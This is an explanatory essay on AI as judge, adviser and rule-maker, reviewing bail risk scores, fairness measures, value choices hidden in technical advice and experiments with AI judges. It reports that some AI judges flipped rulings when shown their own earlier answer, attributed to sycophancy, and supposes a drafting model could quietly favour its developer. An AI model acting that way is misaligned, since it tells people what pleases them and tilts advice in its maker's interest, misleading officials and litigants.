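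Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if its predictions match actual rates, so that about 60 per cent of defendants given a 60 per cent chance of missing court do miss it. Calibration alone does not make a score fair. A bail tool might call defendants "high risk" when their chance of missing court is 60 per cent and "low risk" when it is 20 per cent, with both figures correct in each of two groups of 100 people.

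| | High risk | Low risk | Would attend, but scored high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 people, 30 miss court | 50 people, 10 miss court | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Group B | 20 people, 12 miss court | 80 people, 16 miss court | 8 of 72 (11%) |

If judges detain everyone who scores high, people who would have come to court are three times as likely to be jailed if they are in group A as if they are in group B. The tool could equalise those rates only by giving up calibration or its usefulness. Huq acknowledges that the common measures of error conflict in this way, and adds that human judges can distribute their errors just as unevenly while making more of them. But someone has to choose which measure of fairness the tool should meet, so a right to good calibration depends on a legislature, court or agency having made that choice.

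The two approaches also differ on appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that individual appeals to people can raise the total number of errors. Suppose a program grades 1,000 pupils and gets 100 wrong. Sixty families appeal, many of them wealthy, and only 20 of the 60 have a wrong grade. If the reviewers correct 15 of those 20 and mistakenly raise 20 of the other 40, the number of wrong grades rises to 105. The article recommends reviewing the tool's overall performance as well as individual cases. But a purely statistical review would have left Catherine Taylor without housing. An agency needs to offer individual appeals for people like her, and can test them by checking whether reviewers reverse the right decisions.

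Huq disagrees with Engin and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Huq excludes morally charged judgements from machine decision-making, along with tasks for which there is nothing suitable to predict. They differ over cases such as bail, where the state uses force based on a prediction. Huq would judge the prediction by its quality, while Engin and colleagues would want a person to make the decision even if the prediction were excellent. The case for a human decision is strongest if bail involves more than prediction, such as deciding how much risk the public should bear to keep an unconvicted person free.

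### Values inside technical advice

Excluding moral judgements from AI's role helps only if people notice when they are asking for one. The "values laundering" objection is that an AI system can make a contested moral or political choice look like a technical finding, so that nobody has to defend it. A clear line between knowledge and judgement would prevent this. Mauro Zamboni, of Stockholm University, proposes such a line in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026). He argues that AI may help a legislature acquire, organise, analyse, compare and communicate knowledge, but that elected institutions should still choose the law's direction, balance competing interests, justify the choice in public and take responsibility for it.

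A carbon tax bill shows how hard the line is to draw. A committee wants the tax to equal the harm that a tonne of carbon dioxide does, and asks an AI system for the figure. That looks like a request for knowledge. Suppose that a tonne emitted today will cause $1,000 of damage in 100 years. Economists convert future damage *D* into a value today with a discount rate *r*:

*V* = *D* / (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰

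They often build the rate from three parts:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption, *η* measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to people as they get richer, and *δ* is how much less people's welfare counts, per year, simply because they live later. If *g* is 2 per cent and *η* is 1, a *δ* of zero gives a discount rate of 2 per cent and a tax of $138 a tonne, while a *δ* of 1 per cent gives a rate of 3 per cent and a tax of $52. Climate measurements cannot settle *δ*, because it expresses how much the living owe to people not yet born.

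Estimating the damage involves further choices. The system has to decide whether harm in other countries counts, and whether losing $100 matters more to a poor farmer than to a rich one. If the committee then asks for a comparison of ways to spend the revenue, the system has to choose which effects get a heading. A table that lists the effect on growth first and puts the effect on poor households in a note favours an income-tax cut over equal payments to every household, even if every number is right.

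A good system could list these assumptions and show the tax under each, leaving the committee to vote on *δ*. But a climate model contains far more assumptions than a committee can vote on, so someone has to decide which ones to show. Opposition members could use a different AI system to look for the assumptions that change the answer most. More capable and widely available AI would weaken the laundering objection, though the members would still have to choose which assumptions to accept.

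A committee can at least summon a human economist and ask why she chose 3 per cent, but it is harder to see where an AI system's defaults come from. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) report in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers mostly train AI systems to follow policies written by companies or to satisfy individual users, and that the key choices are often opaque and receive too little public input. One company's default could therefore enter several countries' tax laws without any legislature debating it.

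Zamboni adds that legislation creates a future, while AI's knowledge depends on the past. A carbon tax is supposed to change how people heat their homes, so old data may predict their response badly. But human advisers also learn from the past, so this is a reason to distrust confident forecasts from either source. His distinction is more useful as a rule about responsibility than as a list of permitted tasks. Under that rule, AI could calculate the tax, but a named member would have to defend the discount rate in debate.

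### What courts come to value

AI could also change what people want from the law. Re and Solow-Niederman expect a move from "equitable justice", in which judges use discretion and moral judgement to fit the result to the case, towards "codified justice", in which standard results take priority. AI is better suited to codified justice. As courts use it more, people may come to see consistency as the main requirement of justice, which would make AI seem even more suitable for court decisions.

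Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on data that can be counted, at the expense of other information, and that this changes the nature of the decision. An eviction program might record that a tenant owes two months' rent and has paid late before, but have no place to record that her boiler failed and the landlord told her not to worry about the rent. If such facts never affect the outcome, tenants will stop mentioning them and lawyers will stop asking. Judges trained in that court may come to decide as the program does, and a later comparison would then find that the judges and the program agree.

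The worry about numbers applies less to LLMs, which can read the tenant's letters. Solove and Matsumi also argue that algorithms are not yet ready to handle the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and may never be. But discretion has often worked best for people who resemble the judge, so a tenant from a mistrusted minority might do better under a fixed rule. A legislature may also reasonably choose more uniformity, as it does when it tightens sentencing guidelines. The objection is strongest when nobody has chosen the uniformity. Courts can guard against that by continuing to decide a random sample of cases without AI and comparing both the reasons and the results with those in cases that used it.

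### One model in every courtroom

Judges have different prejudices, which is bad for consistency but makes it hard for anyone to control them all. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that democracies should use AI in ways that spread power. They are open to independent judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about a dominant product, built and run by a large technology company, becoming standard throughout the judiciary.

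Appeals can offer less protection against mistakes when both courts rely on the same AI model. Suppose trial judges misread a certain clause in 10 per cent of cases, every such case goes to appeal, and appeal judges independently overlook the mistake 10 per cent of the time. Only 1 per cent of cases would then end with the wrong decision. If both courts instead rely on the same model, and it misreads the clause as often as the trial judges did, the appeal may correct none of the mistakes, leaving 10 per cent of cases wrongly decided. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes, but the second court would still add little protection against those that remained.

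In *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) argues that lawyers can't examine or contest a proprietary system's reasoning on appeal, while its owners can change the system in secret. The article is a polemic, and its claim that AI will be just as biased as judges is a prediction. But the danger of secret changes, which Volokh also takes seriously, exists even if the system starts out unbiased. A dossier and version record like those Caputo proposes would help, as would a court-owned model.

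Better AI could make concentration more likely. If one product clearly outperforms the rest, each judge has a good reason to choose it, and the judiciary can end up with a single supplier without anyone planning it. Courts could require a different supplier's model on appeal, but the two models would sometimes disagree, and courts would lose some of the consistency that attracted them to AI. Schneier and Sanders see a similar choice in legislatures, where members could use AI to turn their own principles into bills with less help from lobbyists, or party leaders and interest groups could use it to supply members with ready-made positions.

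### AI and the law that governs AI

Companies that build AI have a direct interest in AI law, and legislators may use those companies' products to write it. Suppose a bill makes developers liable for "serious incidents", and an aide asks an AI model to define the term. Developers would pay far less if the threshold were fifty deaths than if it were one hospital admission. The model's definition could favour its maker even if nobody at the company intended it, for example because training rewarded answers that count as moderate under the company's policies. A committee would struggle to detect that bias in a single well-drafted clause.

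The circularity also undermines one promising remedy for hidden values. Kolt and colleagues propose designing AI systems to follow the law, because democracies ideally make law through open and accountable processes that companies lack. The proposal is strong because law is independent of the AI systems it would control. If AI systems help write and interpret statutes, and developers then train new systems to obey those statutes, part of the standard comes from AI itself.

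Legislators have a conflict of interest when they vote on their own pay and the rules for their own elections, and many countries have given some of those decisions to independent bodies. A parliament could likewise have people draft bills about AI without its help, or use models from several companies and publish the prompts and drafts. This would add little work, since few bills concern AI, but the parliament would still need staff who can draft without AI. These safeguards would be needed even with more capable models, because a committee can't tell whether a model is subtly biased unless someone independent can test it.

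The problem is worse if a later parliament can't undo the arrangement. Engin and colleagues argue that a decision is not fully legitimate if it commits future citizens to a system they can't readily change. A statute might, for example, define a family's benefit as whatever amount a named program calculates. A new government that wanted to change the benefit would first need the program, and probably its supplier, to find out what the law was. A legislature can avoid this by enacting the rule in words and treating the software as one way of applying it.

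## Tests of AI as judge or rule-maker

Supporters expect AI to apply the law evenly, while critics expect it to miss things a good judge would notice. Researchers have begun to test such predictions by having an AI system make the decision itself. Most experiments imitate courts, because researchers can give a model the same case file as a human judge.

### Precedent and sympathy

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, an appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The case came from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically, and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or departed from it. Someone who decided purely on the law would respond to the precedent and ignore the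 portrayal.

In the original study, as summarised by Arbel and Hoffman, changing the defendant's identity moved the share of federal judges who upheld the lower court by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how the defendant was portrayed, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran therefore call it a formalist, meaning that it decides by legal rules alone. They tried to make it behave more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and the two researchers lightly edited.

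The summary treats GPT-4o's similarity to the students as a weakness, on the premise that experienced judges are better at the job. The experiment can't test that premise, because there is no agreed right answer to the appeal. One could equally conclude that GPT-4o did what judges promise to do and that the judges did not. Posner and Saran added a note to the summary saying they doubt there are many cases where strict rules are desirable and emotion would only cloud the judgment. A defendant whom judges tend to dislike might prefer strict rules.

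The human sample is also small. With 15 or 16 judges on each side, a gap of 45 points has a margin of error of up to about 35 points, and everyone decided the same unusual case. Posner and Saran couldn't make GPT-4o less rigid by prompting it, but a developer might still be able to train a less rigid model.

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a follow-up on choice of law, the question of which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. The result supports D'Amato, who wanted computers to settle such questions, but a model that applied the rules perfectly would still have followed the precedents that the Wisconsin Supreme Court abandoned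 in 1965.

### An entrance exam for adjudicators

Judges also have to write sound decisions, and researchers tested whether LLMs could do this by giving three models the 2025 entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and its support office wanted to know how far LLMs could help its members. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller model trained mainly on Polish text. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law, followed by a two-hour paper in which candidates write a judgment on an invented or adapted case.

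The models scored adequately on the questions, but none passed the written paper. They miscited legal provisions, invented material and argued weakly. Karp and colleagues point to a similar result from Brazil's bar exam, where LLMs passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote legal documents that specialists judged incomplete or incoherent.

The team also had an LLM mark the written judgments, a common low-cost way to test AI, but its marks often differed from the official examiners'. The models' scores had looked satisfactory in preliminary trials on past papers. An agency that relies on one model to check another's drafts could therefore approve a tool that its own examiners would fail. For the same reason, the panel of readers in Volokh's contest would have to be people.

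One exam with one written case is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Newer models have surpassed those that failed it in 2025, so the result doesn't show that a 2026 model would fail. An agency would still need human examiners to find out whether it would.

### Better advocates and rephrased questions

A judge should change her mind when a lawyer makes a good point, but she shouldn't rule for whichever side has the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how much the quality of the advocate affects an AI judge's decisions. They took 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so experts could defend either answer. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty AI judges, a mix of models given more or less time to reason,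 then read one argument for each side and decided the cases.

Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the advocate's skill made no difference, each would win about half the time. They define persuadability for a pair of advocates as

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins and *n* is the number of trials. If the better advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, *p* is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the distance from an even split. Averaged over all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63 and 90 per cent.

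They then ran three more tests. In the first, they swapped the order of the two arguments. In the second, they gave each judge only an argument against the answer it had reached without hearing from either side. In the third, they showed each judge both that earlier answer and the argument against it.

| AI judge | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Ruling changed when order swapped | Changed by opposing argument alone | Changed when also shown its earlier answer |
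|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns.

GPT-5-nano was close to guessing, which is the only reason it looks the hardest to sway in the first column. Swapping the order changed its ruling 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Some changes in every row reflect ordinary variation between runs. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no arguments to read, gave its usual answer in only 92 per cent of runs. For almost every model, though, swapping the order caused more changes than that.

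Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when it read only the opposing argument, but it did so in more than half of trials when the conversation also contained its own earlier ruling. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which can result from training a model to be helpful. A court that let the losing side comment on an AI's draft ruling might trigger the same behaviour. Starting a new session and presenting both sides' arguments again would be safer.

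Advocates won partly on the substance of their arguments. When Suttle and Lillis gave an advocate the arguments that real lawyers had used in the case, its win rate against an uninformed copy of itself rose in all eight match-ups, though usually only slightly. But the AI judges also responded to something that people didn't. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of those pairs, so their judgments aren't a reliable standard either.

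No human judges decided these cases on the same arguments, so the study can't show that AI is easier to sway than people. Good advocacy presumably sways human judges too, which is why rich clients pay for leading barristers. If both sides could use the same AI advocate, most of the advantage would disappear, but a tenant with a free, outdated model would still be at a disadvantage against a landlord with the latest one. Most of the judge models date from 2025, and later ones may be harder to sway.

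Even when no advocate is involved, a model's answer can depend on how the question is worded. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi points to prompt wording, the choice of model, and the method of turning a model's output into an answer, such as recording the word it prints or the probability it gives to "yes". Arbel and Hoffman, who are much more hopeful about such tools, found a milder form of the problem. They gave models each of 145 contract disputes twice, asking once whether party A should win and once whether party B should. The two answers were consistent about 85 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the winner depended on which party the question named.

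This instability is compatible with the perfect consistency Posner described, because rules settled the answer to his choice-of-law problem, while Suttle and Lillis chose cases where the law left room for disagreement. For such close calls, Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### When several models agree

A court could try to cancel out such accidents by taking the majority answer from several models, as Volokh suggested, but that works only if the models make different mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman's experiment can test whether they do, because the real contract contains the right answer. They had six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, predict a hidden clause in 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026. The models chose the correct answer from four options 87 per cent of the time.

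All six models missed the same five contracts and got the same 87 right. If each model had a 13 per cent chance of missing any given contract and made its mistakes independently, the chance of all six missing the same one would be 0.13⁶, or about 1 in 200,000, and all six would have been right on about 52 contracts.

Agreement among the six models was still informative. They all gave the same answer on 89 contracts, and that answer was correct on 87 of them, or 98 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the best single model. The other two were among the five contracts that every model got wrong. But a judge who saw only the models' answers could not tell which two of the unanimous answers were mistaken.

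There were five contracts that every model got wrong. Arbel and Hoffman, using a model to help classify them, concluded that all five reversed a usual market or legal default. One let a company pass on its licence to anyone without the owner's consent. So even when models all agree, their answer deserves less trust if the parties have bargained for something unusual.

Repeating the question doesn't help either. In a separate test with three contracts, Arbel and Hoffman ran each of the six models 20 times. One contract concerned a drinks company that forecast a need for extra bottles and then refused to take them. In 84 runs, the models correctly predicted that the company had to pay. But when asked what price the supplier could charge, they were wrong in all 84, and in 81 they gave the contract price. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the models relied too heavily on the prices listed in the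 contract's first section. The human participants did much better on the price question.

Models may make the same mistakes because they share general expectations. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the titles of these three contracts, the models still identified 68 per cent of the hidden terms, compared with 88 per cent when they had the text. The test also covers only terms that the parties had agreed. Many real disputes arise because the parties never agreed on the point, so a court would have no hidden clause to check the models' answers against and could not calculate how often unanimous models were right.

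### What counts as reasonable, and for whom

Questions about what is reasonable have no answer key. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 LLMs from six developers and 500 people recruited online about 25 quantities that matter in law, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat and how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. About half the people gave a reasonable figure, and the rest gave an ideal one. Each model gave a reasonable figure 20 times per question.

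The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less, and sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Under a flexible standard, a landlord with a burst pipe needs to give less notice than one who wants to repaint. The questions included no such circumstances, and the researchers told the models to give a number without reasoning, so the study can't show how the models would handle a full case. Matching public opinion would not always be enough either. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025) cites scholars who disagree about whether "reasonable" describes how people behave or prescribes how they should.

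The models' answers also favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and they were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive and ask for more research. If the results hold up, they matter for law-making as well as for courts. Two of the questions asked how many days the government may detain an immigrant in order to remove them, and how many months an employer may stop a former worker from joining a competitor. Legislatures often write such numbers into statutes. An aide who asked an LLM for a reasonable figure could get one that favours employers, and aides in other offices would probably get nearly the same one.

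Other researchers have found a slant to the left. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked about 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents saw the answers to most questions as left-leaning, and telling the models to be neutral reduced that impression. Both findings can be true, because a model could sound progressive in an essay on gun control and still suggest a long ban on joining a competitor.

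The form of the test also affects the results. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave different answers when they could respond freely than when they had to pick an option from a political questionnaire. Patel and colleagues required a bare number, which could distort answers in a similar way. None of these studies had a model draft a bill, so a parliament that wants to check its system for slant would have to test it on the clauses, summaries and estimates it plans to request.

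### A redistribution scheme that players chose

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, describes a test of rules for sharing money. The AI laboratory DeepMind led the project. Groups of four people played an online game for money. Each player received some coins, often in unequal amounts, and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grew, and a rule then divided it among the players.

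The choice of rule makes a large difference. Suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The pot holds 11 coins and grows by 60 per cent to 17.6.

| Rule for dividing the pot | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

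Koster and colleagues compared human-designed rules like these with one designed by AI. They trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted. A second system then tried rules on these simulated players and adjusted the rules to win as many votes as possible. When real people played under both the AI's rule and a human-designed one, a majority voted for the AI's. Its rule reduced the inequality that players started with and penalised those who contributed little.

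The system found the rule, but the researchers decided that the best rule was the one with the most votes. In a group with one rich player and three poor ones, a rule can win by pleasing only the three. Koster and colleagues acknowledged the danger of a tyranny of the majority and did not present their work as a case for AI government. Their players could also try both rules before choosing, which voters can rarely do. The simulated players had learned from people playing the same game, but a new tax can lead people to move house, hide income or change jobs in ways that no earlier data recorded. The system was a purpose-built network rather than an LLM, so better chatbots haven't made the result obsolete, but it offers little evidence of how a chatbot would design a tax.

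In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues later applied the method to a shared resource that lasts only if people give enough back. This time they trained the system to maximise the players' total return. It produced a larger and more equal surplus than the standard rules, partly by temporarily cutting payments to people who gave too little back. The researchers then studied what the system did and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, which was more popular with players. A legislature could likewise use AI to search for a promising rule, which members would then put into plain words, debate and amend.

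## Trials of AI as an adviser

Trials of AI as an adviser have to test whether officials make better decisions with its advice and whether they still make those decisions themselves. Most of the evidence comes from bail decisions, because American judges have used risk scores for years and researchers can compare the predictions with what defendants did next.

### Why bail records are hard to read

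Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 300. Court records show which of the 700 missed a hearing or were arrested again, but not what the 300 would have done if released. If a program would have released 100 of those 300, nobody knows how those 100 would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

A lenient program can look safer than it is if researchers assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age, with the same charge and criminal record. A judge may have jailed a man because of something the record omits, such as a threat he made in the courtroom, and he would then be more dangerous than his record suggests.

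*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) offers a better solution. Courts in the data assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Lenient judges released people whom strict ones would have jailed, and what happened in those cases helped to fill in the missing outcomes. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about their outcomes.

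They then simulated what would have happened if a program had made the decisions. It could have cut crime, which they measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. Even a model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, perhaps because it applied their habits more consistently.

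These gains assume that the program's decision always takes effect. But when a court adopts a risk score, judges remain free to ignore it.

### Two randomised trials

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how seeing a risk score affects judges' decisions. To their knowledge, it was the first randomised trial of such a score in real criminal cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. It rates the risk that he will miss court and the risk that he will be arrested again, each from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violence. A local formula turns these scores into a recommendation to release him on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. Court staff gave the judge a printout only if the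 case number ended in an even digit.

Random assignment also lets researchers compare error rates without knowing what every defendant would have done. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 700 people in both. Without the score, 500 of the 700 stay out of trouble, and with it, 520 do. The score has prevented 20 bad releases. It has also prevented about 20 unnecessary bail orders, because chance should have put about the same number of harmless people in each group, whatever that number is, and 20 more of them are now free.

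In the real trial, the judge released 705 of 943 people on a signature without seeing the PSA printout and 705 of 948 after seeing it. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 per cent of cases without the printout and in about 75 per cent with it. A court that counted only matches could easily conclude that the judge followed the tool in three cases out of four, although the tool raised agreement by only five or six cases in 100.

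*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same interim data and found that the printout did not significantly change the judge's error rate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because the PSA recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble. An LLM deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

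A larger trial in Utah found that judges did respond to the PSA, though they still rejected most of its recommendations to release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from four counties. When the PSA favoured release, judges agreed about 20 per cent of the time without seeing its advice and about 28 per cent of the time after seeing it. Cases in which the judge imposed cash bail although the PSA favoured release made up 52.7 per cent of all cases when judges did not see the recommendation and 46.1 per cent when they did.

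The two courts worked differently, which may explain why their results differed. Utah's judges decided from a file, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers, so the printout was a larger part of what they knew. They were also much harsher than the PSA, while in Dane County the PSA was harsher than the judge. The PSA calculates its scores the same way everywhere, but each place chooses its own formula for turning them into a recommendation, so the tool's advice reflects local policy as well as statistics.

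### What counts as a better decision

Whether Utah's decisions improved depends on how much harm cash bail does compared with a new crime. When Imai and colleagues assumed that bail was more harmful, decisions made with the PSA were more likely to be better than those made without it. Under some assumptions, the data could not show which set of decisions was better.

They also criticise risk scores for predicting only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant. Suppose two defendants each have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest if released, so they get the same risk score. Cash bail would cut the first one's chance to 10 per cent but leave the second one's at 40, perhaps because he would pay and go back to the same life. If a court thinks imposing cash bail is a fifth as bad as a new crime, bail is worth imposing on the first defendant, because it prevents 0.3 crimes on average and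 does as much harm as 0.2 crimes. It isn't worth imposing on the second, because it does the same harm without preventing any crime.

Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would compare the likely results of each possible decision. They have developed the mathematics but not a tool that a court could use. In making their estimates, they also assume that they saw everything that influenced the judges. That is plausible in Utah, where judges worked from files, but would be much less plausible in a court that holds hearings.

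Courts also have to decide how a tool's errors should be distributed among groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the program some judges consult before sentencing, was unfair to Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

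Both claims can be true. This is the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Huq acknowledges, and it arises when the groups' base rates, meaning the shares who reoffend, differ. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and *v* the share of people with that label who reoffend. Correct labels make up *sp* of the group, so wrong ones make up *sp*(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend gives the rate at which the tool wrongly labels harmless people:

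*f* = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *s* and *v* are both 60 per cent, *f* is 40 per cent in a group where half reoffend, but only 13 per cent in a group where a quarter do. More data would remove the conflict only if it made the tool's predictions perfect.

The base rates may also be misleading. Courts usually count rearrests, and as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, recorded crime depends partly on the resources of local police. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will look more likely to reoffend than people elsewhere who behave the same way. Missed court dates are a more reliable outcome, since they depend much less on where officers patrol.

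### When people overrule the advice

Officials often keep the power to override a program so that they can correct its mistakes. Whether this helps depends on which recommendations they reject.

Suppose a program advises a caseworker whether applicants qualify for a benefit. It is right in 80 of 100 cases, and she would be right in 70 on her own. She rejects 20 of its recommendations and is right in 8 of those cases, or 40 per cent. Since the answer is either yes or no, the program is right in the other 12. She accepts its remaining 68 correct recommendations and fixes 8 of its mistakes, so together they get 76 cases right.

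With *a* for the program's accuracy, *o* for the share of cases she overrides and *q* for the share of overrides in which she is right, their joint accuracy is

*J* = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1)

Here the caseworker and the program together score 0.80 + 0.20 × (0.80 − 1) = 0.76. That is six points better than the caseworker alone but four points worse than the program alone, so whether a trial finds that the advice helped depends on which comparison it makes.

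Her overrides raise joint accuracy above the program's own only if more than half of them are right. Someone who is usually right can still fall short of that. If she and the program made their mistakes independently, they would disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and she would be right in 14 of those and the program in 24. If she overrode it in all 38, only 37 per cent of her overrides would be right, and joint accuracy would fall back to 70 per cent.

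She does better by overriding the program only when she has information that the program lacks, for example that an applicant missed an interview because he was in hospital. If she made 5 overrides instead of 20 and was right in 4 of them, their joint accuracy would be 83 per cent, which neither could reach alone.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared the results of each judge in one large American city with those an algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of judges did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

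The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about the same experience and political affiliations as their colleagues, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The better judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money when deciding on bail, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

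The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by dramatic cases. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk people, although this did not reduce misconduct. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of risk.

The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group had about six members. A court could not safely identify its own best judges by their backgrounds. It would have to record each judge's overrides and track the outcomes, and a judge might need years to accumulate enough cases. The judges in this study were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. Where the law lets judges consider other things, such as who will look after a defendant's children, misconduct is an incomplete measure of their decisions.

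These results seem to contradict Dane County's, where the judge did better than the PSA. One likely reason is that Angelova and colleagues held the share of people released constant, which tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which also depend on the local formula's threshold for recommending cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. In that case, officials should adjust the threshold before concluding that the tool or the judge is at fault.

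### Whether the person still decides

An official who accepts a recommendation may have checked it and agreed, may not have checked it, or may want protection if the decision goes wrong. Only the second is automation bias, but all three look the same in court records.

Protection from blame appears to affect how judges respond to algorithmic advice. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky bail cases in which some judges' files contained a recommendation and others did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If she releases a man who then commits a robbery, she can say that she followed the official advice. If she already wanted to release him, the advice freed her to act on her own judgement. But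 a recommendation to jail could equally make her afraid to release someone she thinks is harmless.

This influence may not last. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Judges changed their bail decisions considerably at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a similar decline in Virginia, which introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison.

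Virginia's judges were also more lenient than the score advised towards some offenders, depending on age, marriage and employment, and harsher towards Black offenders. Overriding the tool can therefore bring back a prejudice that it was supposed to reduce. According to a simulation, judges who always followed the advice would have sent fewer people to prison and given shorter sentences, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score.

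In laboratory experiments, people also tend to use advice too little. Participants in one study changed their prediction about a defendant in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but they were still much less accurate than the algorithm.

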